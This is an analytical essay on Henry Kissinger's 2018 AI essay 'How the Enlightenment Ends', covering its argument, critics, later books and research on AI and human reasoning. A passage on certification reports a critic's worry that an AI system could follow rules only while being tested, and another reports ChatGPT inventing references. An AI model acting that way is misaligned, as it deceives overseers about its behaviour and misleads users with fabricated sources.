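# Henry Kissinger's "How the Enlightenment Ends": its argument, its critics and its influence

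## What the essay says and how it came to be written

*How the Enlightenment Ends* is an essay about artificial intelligence that Henry Kissinger published in The Atlantic in June 2018. Kissinger argues that machines now reach useful results in ways people cannot follow, and that societies that come to depend on those results may lose the ability to explain their own world. He wrote as a historian, admitted that he lacked technical competence, and ended by asking AI developers and the US government to address the problem.

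Kissinger (1923–2023) was a German-born Harvard professor who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and as secretary of state from 1973 to 1977. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1973, according to *Henry A Kissinger*, a short biography from his publisher, Hachette Book Group. He was 94 when the essay came out and still divisive. *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes protesters gathering with a banner that included the words "war criminal" near the hall where he gave a talk under the essay's title.

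### The Enlightenment and the game-playing programs

The Enlightenment was the European movement of the late 17th and 18th centuries that made reason and inquiry, rather than religious authority, the test of belief. John Locke and Immanuel Kant are among its best-known thinkers. Kissinger uses the word broadly, more or less as a synonym for the "Age of Reason", and is interested in the change in how people saw the world. In TIME's 2021 interview *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, he described this change as a slow move from a religious view of the world to one based on reason.

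His examples of AI come mostly from board games, and they depend on a training method called self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Programmers supply the rules and a way of telling a win from a loss, but they don't have to tell the program which moves are good. The program plays a game against a copy of itself, and the training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers so that the choices that led to the win become a little more likely. This repeats millions of times.

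DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the two programs that matter here, AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo plays Go, a board game of territory with far more possible positions than chess. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, watched the Seoul match. In SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a podcast from the think tank he chairs, he recalls that the 37th move of the second game made no sense to the Korean experts. DeepMind's engineers told him that they were simply keeping the program's probability of winning above 50%. AlphaZero followed in late 2017 and learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone.

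### A session he nearly skipped

Kissinger opens the essay at a conference on transatlantic issues that had AI on its agenda. He nearly skipped the session because the subject lay outside his usual concerns, but the start of the talk kept him there. The speaker described a computer program that would soon challenge international champions at Go, and insisted that no one could have programmed this ability in advance and that the machine had trained itself by practice. Kissinger writes that he was amazed a computer could master the game. He began to wonder how such machines would affect history if they gained knowledge by their own processes and used it for ends that people might have no category for.

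Schmidt does not appear in this version, though he does in later ones. At the Council on Foreign Relations' Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology in December 2021, Kissinger said that he had been trying to avoid the earlier lecture, and that Schmidt, whom he did not know very well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

The two had met years before. Schmidt told SCSP that Kissinger had come up to him at an earlier conference to ask how Google worked and why its results were so bad. Schmidt invited him to the company in 2008, and Kissinger told the staff that Google was a threat to civilization. He later explained to TIME that he feared a single company that could supply information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible, so that truth became relative. The essay uses almost the same phrase about truth in a passage on personalised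 search results, so that part of his argument is much older than his interest in AI.

After the conference, Kissinger organised what the essay calls informal dialogues, with help from acquaintances in technology and the humanities. He told TIME that Schmidt had set up "little seminars" of four or five people, who met every three or four weeks. He writes in the essay that these conversations increased his concerns. They also eventually led to a book with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

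### 2015 or 2016

Kissinger does not name the conference in his essay, and the sources disagree about when it took place. TIME identifies it as the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, a private annual gathering of 120 to 150 politicians, executives, academics and journalists from Europe and North America, which fits "transatlantic issues" well. Kissinger gave the year as 2016 in his MIT talk, as The Tech reported, and in a joint interview about the 2021 book he told Newsweek that it had happened five years earlier. Bove's Fortune article, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (2023), also gives 2016, but it draws on TIME's account, so it is not independent evidence.

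The essay itself points to 2015. Kissinger wrote "three years ago" in The Atlantic's *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), which a blog was already quoting on 16 May 2018. Counting back three years leads to the Bilderberg meeting of 11 to 14 June 2015, in the Austrian Tyrol. The German broadcaster DW reported at the time that the organisers had put artificial intelligence on their list of topics. The list that Bilderberg Meetings (2016) released for the next meeting, in Dresden in June 2016, has no entry for AI, though the nearest entry, "Technological innovation", could have covered a talk about Go.

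The guest lists do not help much. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and the obvious candidate for the speaker, is listed with Schmidt and Kissinger in MDWiki's *2015 Bilderberg Conference*. But all three are also on the 2016 list, which Dykes (2016) reprinted in full in *The List — Bilderberg 2016*. Bilderberg's rules forbid participants to reveal who spoke, and no one takes minutes, so it remains an inference that Hassabis was the speaker.

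The Go program is better evidence of the date. By Kissinger's account, it had yet to face the champions at the time of the talk, and AlphaGo's victories came "in the months following the speech". But AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016. A speaker in Dresden that June would have been describing a famous victory, and it is hard to see why Kissinger would have remembered it as a forecast. The talk could have looked ahead to the match against Ke Jie, whom AlphaGo did not play until 2017, but that would not explain why Kissinger's account leaves out the Lee Sedol match. June 2015 is the more likely date. Kissinger was at both meetings and may have confused them.

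### The argument in steps

Kissinger numbers his three concerns about AI but not the steps of his wider argument, which moves back and forth between history, politics and technology. The steps, in logical order, are roughly as follows.

1. The printing press made the age of reason possible. Kissinger counts it as the technical advance that, until now, did most to change modern history. It let the search for empirical knowledge take the place of religious doctrine. Libraries grew and kept what people found, individual insight and science displaced faith as the main standard of knowledge, and the present world order came out of that way of thinking.

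2. The internet already favours information over reflection. Its users retrieve and manipulate facts more than they put them in context, and they seldom turn to history or philosophy. Search engines learn what each person prefers and tailor the results. Social media floods people with the opinions of others and leaves them little of the solitude in which, Kissinger thinks, they form convictions of their own. Politicians suffer from it as well: once campaigns can target small groups with separate grievances, leaders have no time left to think about the whole.

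3. AI goes beyond automation because it deals with ends. Automation, in Kissinger's distinction, finds mechanical means to an objective that people have prescribed, whereas AI "establishes its own objectives". It keeps taking in data and revising itself, which is why he thinks it inherently unstable. It also makes strategic judgements about the future, an ability people had thought was theirs alone.

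4. The results come without an account of why they hold. An algorithm of this kind is a mathematical interpretation of observed data, and it does not explain the reality that produced the data. Kissinger draws a paradox from this: the world becomes more transparent and more mysterious at the same time.

5. People may treat the results as if they were thought. Kissinger suggests that "artificial intelligence" may be the wrong name, since what the machines do is memorise and compute on an unprecedented scale. Those who try to copy that process, or who merely accept what comes out of it, are in danger of losing the capacity he regards as the essence of human cognition.

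6. Societies may then find that they can no longer interpret the world they live in. Kissinger's term for what they would lose is "explanatory power", the human ability to make sense of the world in terms that have meaning for people.

The title refers to that last step. Near the end of the essay, Kissinger writes that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights spread by a new technology, while the present age has produced a potentially dominating technology and is still looking for a philosophy to guide it. He does not want to stop AI, and he expects it to bring extraordinary benefits in medicine, clean energy and the environment.

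### Three concerns

Kissinger first takes up the danger that AI will produce results no one intended. He thinks a system is more likely to misinterpret its instructions because it lacks context than to turn on its makers, as in science fiction. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to hold friendly conversations in the style of a 19-year-old girl. It soon produced racist and sexist messages. Kissinger acknowledges that some technologists blame a badly run experiment, but he thinks Tay exposed a deeper problem, since people disagree about what "offensive" means, and he asks what could have defined the word for Tay. He also wonders whether people could catch such a program early, or whether small deviations would build up into catastrophic ones.

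Kissinger argues that a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still change how people think and what they value. He returns to the example of Go, which people played to win but also to learn strategies that might help them elsewhere in life. AlphaGo's only purpose was to win, and it "learned" only in the sense of making marginal adjustments to its algorithms. Kissinger says that by winning this way, AI changed the nature of the game, and he asks whether all AI has the same single-minded insistence on prevailing. He leaves open whether people could learn AlphaGo's new moves now that they have seen them.

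Kissinger then turns from games to machines that answer questions. He sees no harm in asking one for the temperature outside, but he asks whether parents want children to learn values from conversation with "untethered algorithms". People make decisions largely by trial and error, and he expects a system that learns exponentially faster to make faster and bigger mistakes. AI researchers often propose to limit these mistakes by writing requirements for "ethical" or "reasonable" outcomes into the program. Kissinger doubts this will work, because whole academic disciplines exist as a result of people's inability to agree on what those words mean.

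His remaining worry is that AI may reach its goal but be unable to give its reasons. The simplest example is the driverless car he introduces earlier in the essay. He asks whether the car would kill a grandparent or a child if circumstances forced it to choose, and whether it could explain the choice. Kissinger imagines two truthful replies. The car might say that it does not know, because it follows mathematical and not human principles, or that the questioner would not understand, because it was trained to act and not to explain. He also asks who would be responsible for such a machine's actions, and whether a legal system designed by people could keep up with it.

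Kissinger uses AlphaZero as an example of something that had already happened. By his account, it took a few hours of self-play to reach a level of chess that had taken human beings 1,500 years, and it played in a style no one had seen before. The example raises both his worry about reasons and his worry about human thinking. He asks where AI will be in five years if a machine can do this in chess within hours, and what will have become of human cognition.

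### The Incas, and four ways of explaining the world

The essay's most striking comparison is a question that Kissinger says occurred to him during the conference talk: could human history "go the way of the Incas"? The Incas ruled a large empire in the Andes until Spanish conquerors overthrew it in the 1530s. Kissinger focuses on the Incas' encounter with a culture that was incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them, and does not discuss the weapons and disease that the Spaniards brought. In his comparison, all of humanity is in the Incas' position, facing something whose workings it has no terms to describe.

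He returns to the idea when he discusses AI that cannot give reasons. Every civilization, he writes, has created ways to explain the world around it: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. He does not define the last two, but by history he presumably means the belief that events follow a direction scholars can discover, and by ideology the political creeds, such as communism, that claimed to account for everything. Since history and ideology had already succeeded reason before AI arrived, the "Enlightenment" of the title must mean something wider than the 18th century, namely the confidence that people can explain their world for themselves. Religion and ideology were also explanations that people made and could understand, whether or not they were true. AI would be the first successor to offer results without explanations,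 and Kissinger's hardest question is what would then happen to human consciousness.

Kissinger had long been preoccupied with these questions. He told TIME that he had written a 300-page undergraduate thesis on "The Meaning of History", and that AI itself fascinated him less than the new period of human consciousness he thought it was bringing about.

### What he asked for

Kissinger thinks the wrong people, or too few of the right ones, are dealing with these questions. Scientists want to explore what is possible and companies see vast markets, so both have reason to push discoveries further and little reason to stop and understand them. Philosophers and other humanities scholars, who helped shape earlier ideas of world order, either do not know how AI works or are in awe of it. Governments look mainly at its uses for security and intelligence.

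He therefore asks AI developers, whom he calls "as inexperienced in politics and philosophy as I am in technology", to put some of the essay's questions to themselves and build the answers into their engineering. He also asks the US government to consider appointing a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision for AI. He notes that other countries had already made AI a major national project, while the United States had not yet systematically studied its implications. He wants that study to have high national priority, above all where it relates AI to humanistic traditions.

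Kissinger wanted the body he proposed to answer to the president and to begin soon, warning that a country that delayed would discover it had started too late. Three years after the essay, he told TIME that professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech had met on Saturday afternoons, when nuclear weapons were new, to discuss how the country should deal with them, and had come up with the idea of arms control. He may have had those meetings in mind as a model. Congress did set up a commission on AI later in 2018, with a remit centred on national security.

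## How critics answered and how Kissinger's later books changed the argument

The first hostile reply came within days of the essay's publication, and a more philosophical one followed in January 2019. By then Kissinger was reworking the argument with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. The three published an article in 2019, a book in 2021 and newspaper articles in 2021 and 2023. A last book, with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out in 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. In these works, he and his co-authors fixed some of the essay's faults, left others alone, and became much more hopeful.

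### An old problem

On 18 May 2018 the blog Boing Boing called Kissinger's insights anodyne, poorly argued, years out of date and grounded in "monumental ignorance of his subject". Much of the post concerns his record in office, which has no bearing on whether he was right about AI, but the charge of ignorance is relevant. Kissinger describes a Go program that started from the basic rules, whereas AlphaGo first studied human games. More seriously, he calls AI unstable because it revises itself as it operates, but most systems don't. Developers train them, fix their internal numbers and then release them, and AlphaGo did not change while it was playing Lee Sedol. The chatbot Tay, which picked up language from the people who wrote to it, was closer to his description.

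The blogger also misread Kissinger, claiming that he expects robots to become our overlords, a scenario he sets aside as science fiction. The blogger concedes Kissinger's main point, that people find the reasoning of machine-learning models hard or impossible to follow, and adds that nearly everyone agrees. This condition, in which people can use a system's results but cannot follow its reasons, is usually called opacity. The remaining charge, that Kissinger came late to the problem, is correct. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding work on "explainable AI" in 2017. But Kissinger was interested in what a lack of reasons would do to a civilization, which the work DARPA funded did not address.

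A better objection comes near the end of the post. Companies use American computer-crime and copyright law to stop outsiders from examining their algorithms, so some opacity has a legal cause. Kissinger doesn't mention this kind, although a legislature could reduce it fairly easily. Disclosure would not remove the opacity that comes from how the systems work, however. Even if DeepMind published every number inside AlphaZero, a grandmaster would not find in them a reason for sacrificing a bishop.

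### Whether the Enlightenment has ended

The philosopher Yuk Hui, in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), accepts more of Kissinger's premises but rejects the title. He agrees that technology spread the Enlightenment around the world, but adds that it spread through colonisation, with European ships and weapons, which Kissinger leaves out. Countries that adopted modern technology also adopted its standard of progress, until every society was measuring itself along what Hui calls a single "global time-axis". Technology no longer had to spread Enlightenment philosophy, because it had replaced that philosophy as the standard for what counts as an advance. AI speeds this process up, so Hui thinks it continues the Enlightenment. He traces Kissinger's mood to Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of Western decline and one of the subjects of Kissinger's undergraduate thesis.

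The best reply to Hui is that he and Kissinger mean different things by "Enlightenment". Hui means the organisation of the world by universal, technical reason, which could flourish in a society where nobody understands the machines. People in that same society could lose the confidence that they can explain their world for themselves, which is what Kissinger means by the word. Hui comes close to granting this when he writes that technology has "ended or accomplished the Enlightenment" and now follows its own direction. His argument is a stronger objection to Kissinger's title than to his fear that people will lose this confidence.

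Hui also complains that Kissinger says the age needs a guiding philosophy but never says which one, and this complaint is harder to answer. Hui discusses some existing candidates, including transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human limits, and has a low opinion of them. Kissinger was asking for a commission to look for an answer, so he did not have to know it in advance, but he and his co-authors were still looking in 2021 and 2023.

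Hui proposes what he calls "cosmotechnics", the idea that different cultures can develop technology within different understandings of the cosmos and the human place in it. He borrows from physics, where a change of direction counts as acceleration, to argue that a society can accelerate by changing direction. He admits that most of this remains to be thought out, and he ends by treating Kissinger's essay as an invitation to do so.

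### What the printing press did

Kissinger's history skips the more than two centuries between Johannes Gutenberg's Bible, printed in Mainz in about 1455, and Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published in 1689. During that time, printing helped faith at least as much as it helped reason. Printers in Mainz were producing indulgences, the Church's certificates of remission from punishment for sin, by 1454. Martin Luther's pamphlets sold in the hundreds of thousands, and the religious wars that followed the Reformation went on until 1648. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for hunting witches, first appeared in the 1480s and went through more than a dozen editions by 1520.

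Even so, the work of the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein supports Kissinger. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), she argued that print mattered because it fixed texts. Scribes added errors when they copied an astronomical table, so the table got worse with each generation of copies. A printer could make hundreds of nearly identical copies. Readers in different cities could compare the same page with the sky and report mistakes, and the printer could correct them in the next edition. Knowledge could then accumulate over generations, so a gap of two centuries does not seriously weaken her account.

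Adrian Johns had disputed the premise in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printers pirated, abridged and botched texts, and they often corrected sheets partway through a run, so copies of the same edition differed. A reader in 17th-century London could not assume that a book's contents matched its title page. Johns argues that people slowly made print reliable through booksellers' guilds, licensing, personal reputations and the customs of bodies such as the Royal Society.

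If Johns is right, the analogy is less gloomy than Kissinger thought. Printing first produced a mass of text that nobody could trust, and the institutions that sorted it came later. AI may be at the same early stage. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis made a similar point on a World Economic Forum podcast. He said that in 1480 printed books still looked handwritten, with no page numbers or title pages, and nobody could have predicted from them what effects print would have. Kissinger could answer that people wrote the texts that were printed, and other people could dispute their reasoning. When an AI system gives no reasons, a guild or a learned society can vouch for its record but cannot supply the missing reasons.

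Kissinger also gives two accounts of how the Enlightenment began. Early in the essay, he says the printing press came first and made the Age of Reason possible. By the end, he writes in The Atlantic that the Enlightenment "started with essentially philosophical insights", which technology only spread. His contrast with the present depends on the second account. If the press came first and philosophy followed, then a powerful technology without a philosophy is normal near the start of a new age.

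Kissinger and his co-authors kept changing the order of events in their history of the Enlightenment. In *The Metamorphosis*, published in The Atlantic in August 2019, the Christian Church splits first and philosophers then supply a replacement for its authority. In the 2021 book, *The Age of AI*, new technology produces the philosophical insights and then spreads them, according to a reader's summary, Frank Diana's *The Age Of AI* (2021). The book still concludes that today's technology "remains in need of a guiding philosophy", a line quoted in Goodreads' *The Age of AI and Our Human Future Quotes*. But if technology also came before philosophy in the past, today's lack of a guiding philosophy is only a delay. A review from Air University Press identified the book's use of the past as an area for improvement.

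### Goals, thought and explanation

Kissinger's claim that AI "establishes its own objectives" is hard to reconcile with his remark that AI playing Go has only one purpose, to win. DeepMind chose that purpose, and self-play could not have changed it. Self-play did produce intermediate aims that nobody had specified, such as giving up a few points to make a win safer, and perhaps Kissinger meant these. But in that case AI, like automation, deals with means, even if its makers did not foresee them, and the two differ only in degree.

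*The Metamorphosis* corrected the claim that AI sets its own goals, saying that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals" and performs "well-specified tasks". It kept the worry that AI might pursue its goals by unforeseen means and gave a better example. Some driverless cars at traffic lights occasionally inch forward alongside impatient human drivers, though none of the rules given to them suggest this. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher did not hold to the correction. In December 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt predicted that computers would increasingly set their own agenda over the next 15 years. In 2023 the three authors asked what would happen if "an element of malice" emerged in AI, which they had called neither malicious nor kind in 2019.

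Kissinger's account of thought has a similar difficulty. He holds that AI neither thinks nor explains, yet he fears that it will surpass human "explanatory power", which it can hardly do if it explains nothing. He should have written "predict" instead. A system can make better predictions or choices than any human theory allows without containing a theory of its own, and people who rely on it have less reason to develop theories themselves.

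Halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found in 2020 by having an AI system search a vast number of compounds, became the favourite example of Kissinger and his co-authors. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, their Wall Street Journal summary of the 2021 book, presents it as a case of AI uncovering parts of reality that people had not perceived. But the case also counts against Kissinger's fear. The researchers went on to study halicin in the laboratory and found that it disrupts the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, even though it remained unclear why the program had selected it. In 2023, Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", which puts the problem more clearly than Kissinger had in 2018 but leaves out that understanding can come afterwards.

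### Kant's guardians

In "What is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant defined enlightenment as a person's way out of self-imposed immaturity, which is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. People impose it on themselves when they have the intelligence to think but lack the courage. Kant's examples of what they rely on instead include a book that understands for them, a pastor who has a conscience for them and a doctor who chooses their diet. The example of the book complicates the claim that the printing press brought about the Enlightenment, since a reader can use a book to avoid thinking.

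By Kant's definition, a machine cannot end the Enlightenment, but people could by deferring to it. Kissinger partly agrees, because one of the dangers he names is "merely accepting the results". Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who works on AI policy, uses Kant to criticize the 2021 book in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The book draws on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* for the idea that human knowledge of reality is limited, which leaves room for AI to perceive more. Rotenberg responds with Kant's 1784 essay, which calls for the courage to use one's own understanding. He finds it hard to imagine Kant welcoming a world of opaque and unaccountable machines.

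Courage does not help much, though, when people cannot examine the reasoning behind a decision. A patient who distrusts Kant's doctor can ask for reasons, study medicine or see somebody else, but a person turned down for a loan by an opaque model may never learn which fact counted against her. Refusing to defer can also carry legal risk. In *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), a review of the book, Joseph Nye asks whether doctors who override a machine's reading of a mammogram will face malpractice suits. Doctors might therefore defer out of prudence, and Kant's charge of cowardice would hardly be fair to them.

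An AI's opacity matters most when no later event will show who was right, as with a refused loan, and less when people can check the result, as with a chess move. The danger is that people will defer to the AI, but in cases like the loan, opacity leaves them few alternatives.

### Where hope came in

*The Metamorphosis* called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and argued that trying to halt it would hand the future to people with more courage. Kissinger's 2018 essay had not called for stopping AI either, but it had not stressed that AI was inevitable. Kissinger and his two co-authors admitted that they differed in how optimistic they were. They also suggested more specific remedies than the commission he had proposed in 2018. Digital assistants might refuse philosophical questions, the law might require a person to take part in reading X-rays, auditors might correct systems that misapply human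 values, and a field of AI ethics might develop on the model of bioethics. The first idea responds to Kissinger's worry about children learning values from an algorithm, but today's chatbots discuss philosophy with anyone who asks.

The larger change came in *The Age of AI*. The essay warned that AI beyond human explanation could leave people in a world without meaning. In the book, AI also reveals more of reality, and Diana's summary describes it as a third way of knowing, alongside faith and reason. The book recommends a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it. It keeps a fair amount of the essay, including the complaint that the internet takes away the solitude in which people form convictions, the claim that society is philosophically unprepared for AI, and the call for a national commission.

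Rotenberg did not find in the book the essay's warning that AI would make bigger mistakes than people, and make them faster. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* found him mostly right but said he exaggerated, since the book has moments of "Kissingerian gloom". Both reviewers cited a passage suggesting that, once AI outperforms people at a task, failing to use it may look "perverse or even negligent". Kissinger, who three years earlier had worried about people who merely accept a machine's results, was now worrying with his co-authors about people who do not accept them.

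Rotenberg goes too far when he says the authors want people simply to accept an unexplained refusal of credit, because they also call for certification, compliance monitoring and auditing. His doubts about whether certification would work are more persuasive. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits during tests and exceeded them afterwards, and Rotenberg sees no reason why a capable AI system could not also follow the rules only while being tested.

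### A divided reception

Nye, a Harvard political scientist, called *The Age of AI* a "fascinating new book" in Project Syndicate. He had tried GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that features heavily in it, and in less than a minute had a plausible false news story about himself. He complained that the book said too little about how people could control AI at home or abroad. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Age of A.I*, dismissed the book as a "stolid and unimaginative primer". John Sutherlin, in his review *The Age of AI* (2023) for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, told readers not to expect a thorough or well-researched account.

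The Nation accused the authors of accepting AI promoters' claims as fact. It pointed out that board games are narrow, that a reporter's Tesla had tried to drive into an oncoming truck in Brooklyn, and that newspaper editors had assembled a much-admired GPT-3 article from the best parts of eight attempts. The last point was a fair caution about demonstrations of that period. But the magazine's larger claim, that the promised benefits never quite arrive, has not held up. OpenAI released ChatGPT within a year, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

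Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticized the book's politics in The American Prospect (2021). They argued that recent progress owed less to new algorithms than to the data and computing power that a few companies control. They also argued that repeated claims of inevitability serve those companies, because people who believe AI can't be stopped won't try to regulate the companies or break them up. Most of the book's examples, they noted, including AlphaZero, AlphaFold and Google Translate, come from Google, its parent company or firms it bought, while Microsoft is represented by its chatbot Tay and Facebook by its flawed content moderation. The book largely omits race, gender and labour, and it omits climate change entirely. It presents the Dutch East India Company as a success story about network effects without mentioning the slave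 trade.

Schmidt's career at Google is relevant to the book's use of the word "inevitable", because how far a society uses AI depends partly on its laws, and Google had a large stake in those laws. His career does not make anything the book says about AlphaZero false. Whittaker and Suchman are much less convincing about the technology. They wrote that the book's AI bore no resemblance to the systems companies were then developing, and they put "advances" in quotation marks, which now looks like a plain misjudgement.

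Their point about examples also applies to the 2018 essay, though they don't make the connection. AlphaZero fits Kissinger's picture of an alien intelligence because it learned without human data and DeepMind could define winning exactly. A hiring program usually learns from employers' past decisions, and the trouble there is that it can resemble those employers too closely and repeat their prejudices.

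### ChatGPT and *Genesis*

*ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, brought back some of the alarm. It reworked the printing analogy again, arguing that the press let scholars repeat and share one another's findings and so led to the scientific method, which is close to Eisenstein's account. In the article's view, Enlightenment knowledge grew in steps that people could test and teach, while ChatGPT gives an answer without showing any steps.

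Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. All six looked plausible, but only one title was real, and its date was wrong. They expected fluent prose to strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a computer produced it, and they thought people's critical thinking and writing might atrophy. They now mentioned a third way of knowing alongside "mystic religiosity" and obedience to an authority that gives no reasons, and wondered what would become of democracy. They wanted people to learn to "challenge rather than obey", which is more or less Kant's demand.

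One passage is confused. The authors suggest that if observation creates reality, as they take quantum theory to hold, then very fast machine observations may speed up that creation. But a quantum measurement is a physical interaction with the thing measured, and a language model makes no such measurement when it processes text. Gizmodo called the authors "The AI Stooges" and objected that ChatGPT couldn't do elementary arithmetic, though its successors soon could. Roger Berkowitz, in *The New Human-Machine World* (2023), a piece for Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center, thought the article important.

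The last book, *Genesis* (2024), by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit" and has chapters on prosperity and science as well as politics and security. Its publisher, Hachette Australia, says AI could help with climate change, conflict and inequality, but also warns that it may usurp people's "power of independent judgment and action". Kirkus Reviews found a long section on how people might live once AI has made work unnecessary, and a great deal about AI in government. In 2018 Kissinger had feared a machine that made mistakes faster than people could, whereas Kirkus describes one that always makes the correct choice. The difficulty is that people may not want to give up their free will to it, while autocrats may find it attractive.

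## What studies show about AI and human reasoning

Kissinger and his co-authors argued from examples and collected no data. Other researchers have since tested parts of the argument, mostly without him in mind. Some have studied whether people can learn from a machine that gives no reasons, and others have studied whether people who rely on AI get worse at thinking for themselves. In 2026 mathematicians suddenly had to find out whether they could understand proofs that no person had written.

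### Learning the machine's moves

The essay left open whether people could learn AlphaGo's new moves. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) give fairly clear evidence that Go players could. They took more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and had KataGo, a later program that also plays better than any human, choose its own move in each position. A human move scored higher the closer the chance of winning after it was to the chance after KataGo's move. The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017.

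Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, a move that produced a previously unrecorded sequence scored about 0.6 percentage points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, which closed most of the gap.

Kissinger worried about people who merely copy the machine, and a professional could have got some of these results by memorising a program's moves. Shin and colleagues checked for this, and memorising can't explain all of the improvement they found. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, which come after nearly every game has departed from recorded sequences, and so did replies to opponents who had just strayed from KataGo's preferred line.

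This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, though after 66 flat years a coincidence is hard to believe. The scoring also depends on KataGo, so a player who picks up the style of a Go program will tend to score better. Because the data consist only of moves, they don't show whether professionals understand why their new moves are better. If professionals have improved without being able to explain their choices, Kissinger would be wrong about learning but not necessarily about explanation.

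*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to explanation. AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that appeared with the plans the program chose but not with those it rejected. They discarded patterns that added nothing to what human games already contained, and patterns that a second program could not learn from. They called the rest concepts and chose positions in which each one mattered.

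Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They saw AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, with no explanation in words, and then tried new positions built on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoking a pawn advance, and then moved it to the same square. The detour looks like a waste of time, but the advanced pawn weakens the enemy king's position and, in one line, lets White sacrifice the queen later. AlphaZero gave no reason for the detour, but the grandmaster could explain it after seeing the calculations.

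The experiment was tiny, with each player seeing only 12 to 16 positions at each stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle. There was no control group, the last set may have been easier, and "correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero. One grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space. Still, the result weakens Kissinger's claim that such a machine leaves people with nothing to understand, because researchers who knew where to look in AlphaZero's numbers could use them to teach.

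### When the machine does the work

These were some of the best players in the world, and they had every reason to study. But most people who use AI want to finish a task. AI can then cause deskilling, where people lose an ability, or never develop it, because the machine does the work.

In the best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in all, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only their books and notes. The second also had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would answer whatever they asked, and the third had a version that teachers had prepared to give hints and withhold the solution. The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. On an exam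 taken afterwards without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had only books and notes, while students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of students who choose to use AI with students who don't. But the study covered only one school, the exam followed soon after the practice, and the ordinary chatbot got about half the problems wrong, which may explain some of the damage. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students would also be more tempted to copy from it.

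Adults who are learning something new seem to have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 programmers tasks in an unfamiliar software library and let a random half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Programmers who asked it to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

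Medicine offers a different test, because doctors have already learned the skill they might lose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers counted only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

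That is a worrying drop in something that affects whether patients get cancer. But the comparison covers two short periods in one country, without random assignment, so the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain part of the drop. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

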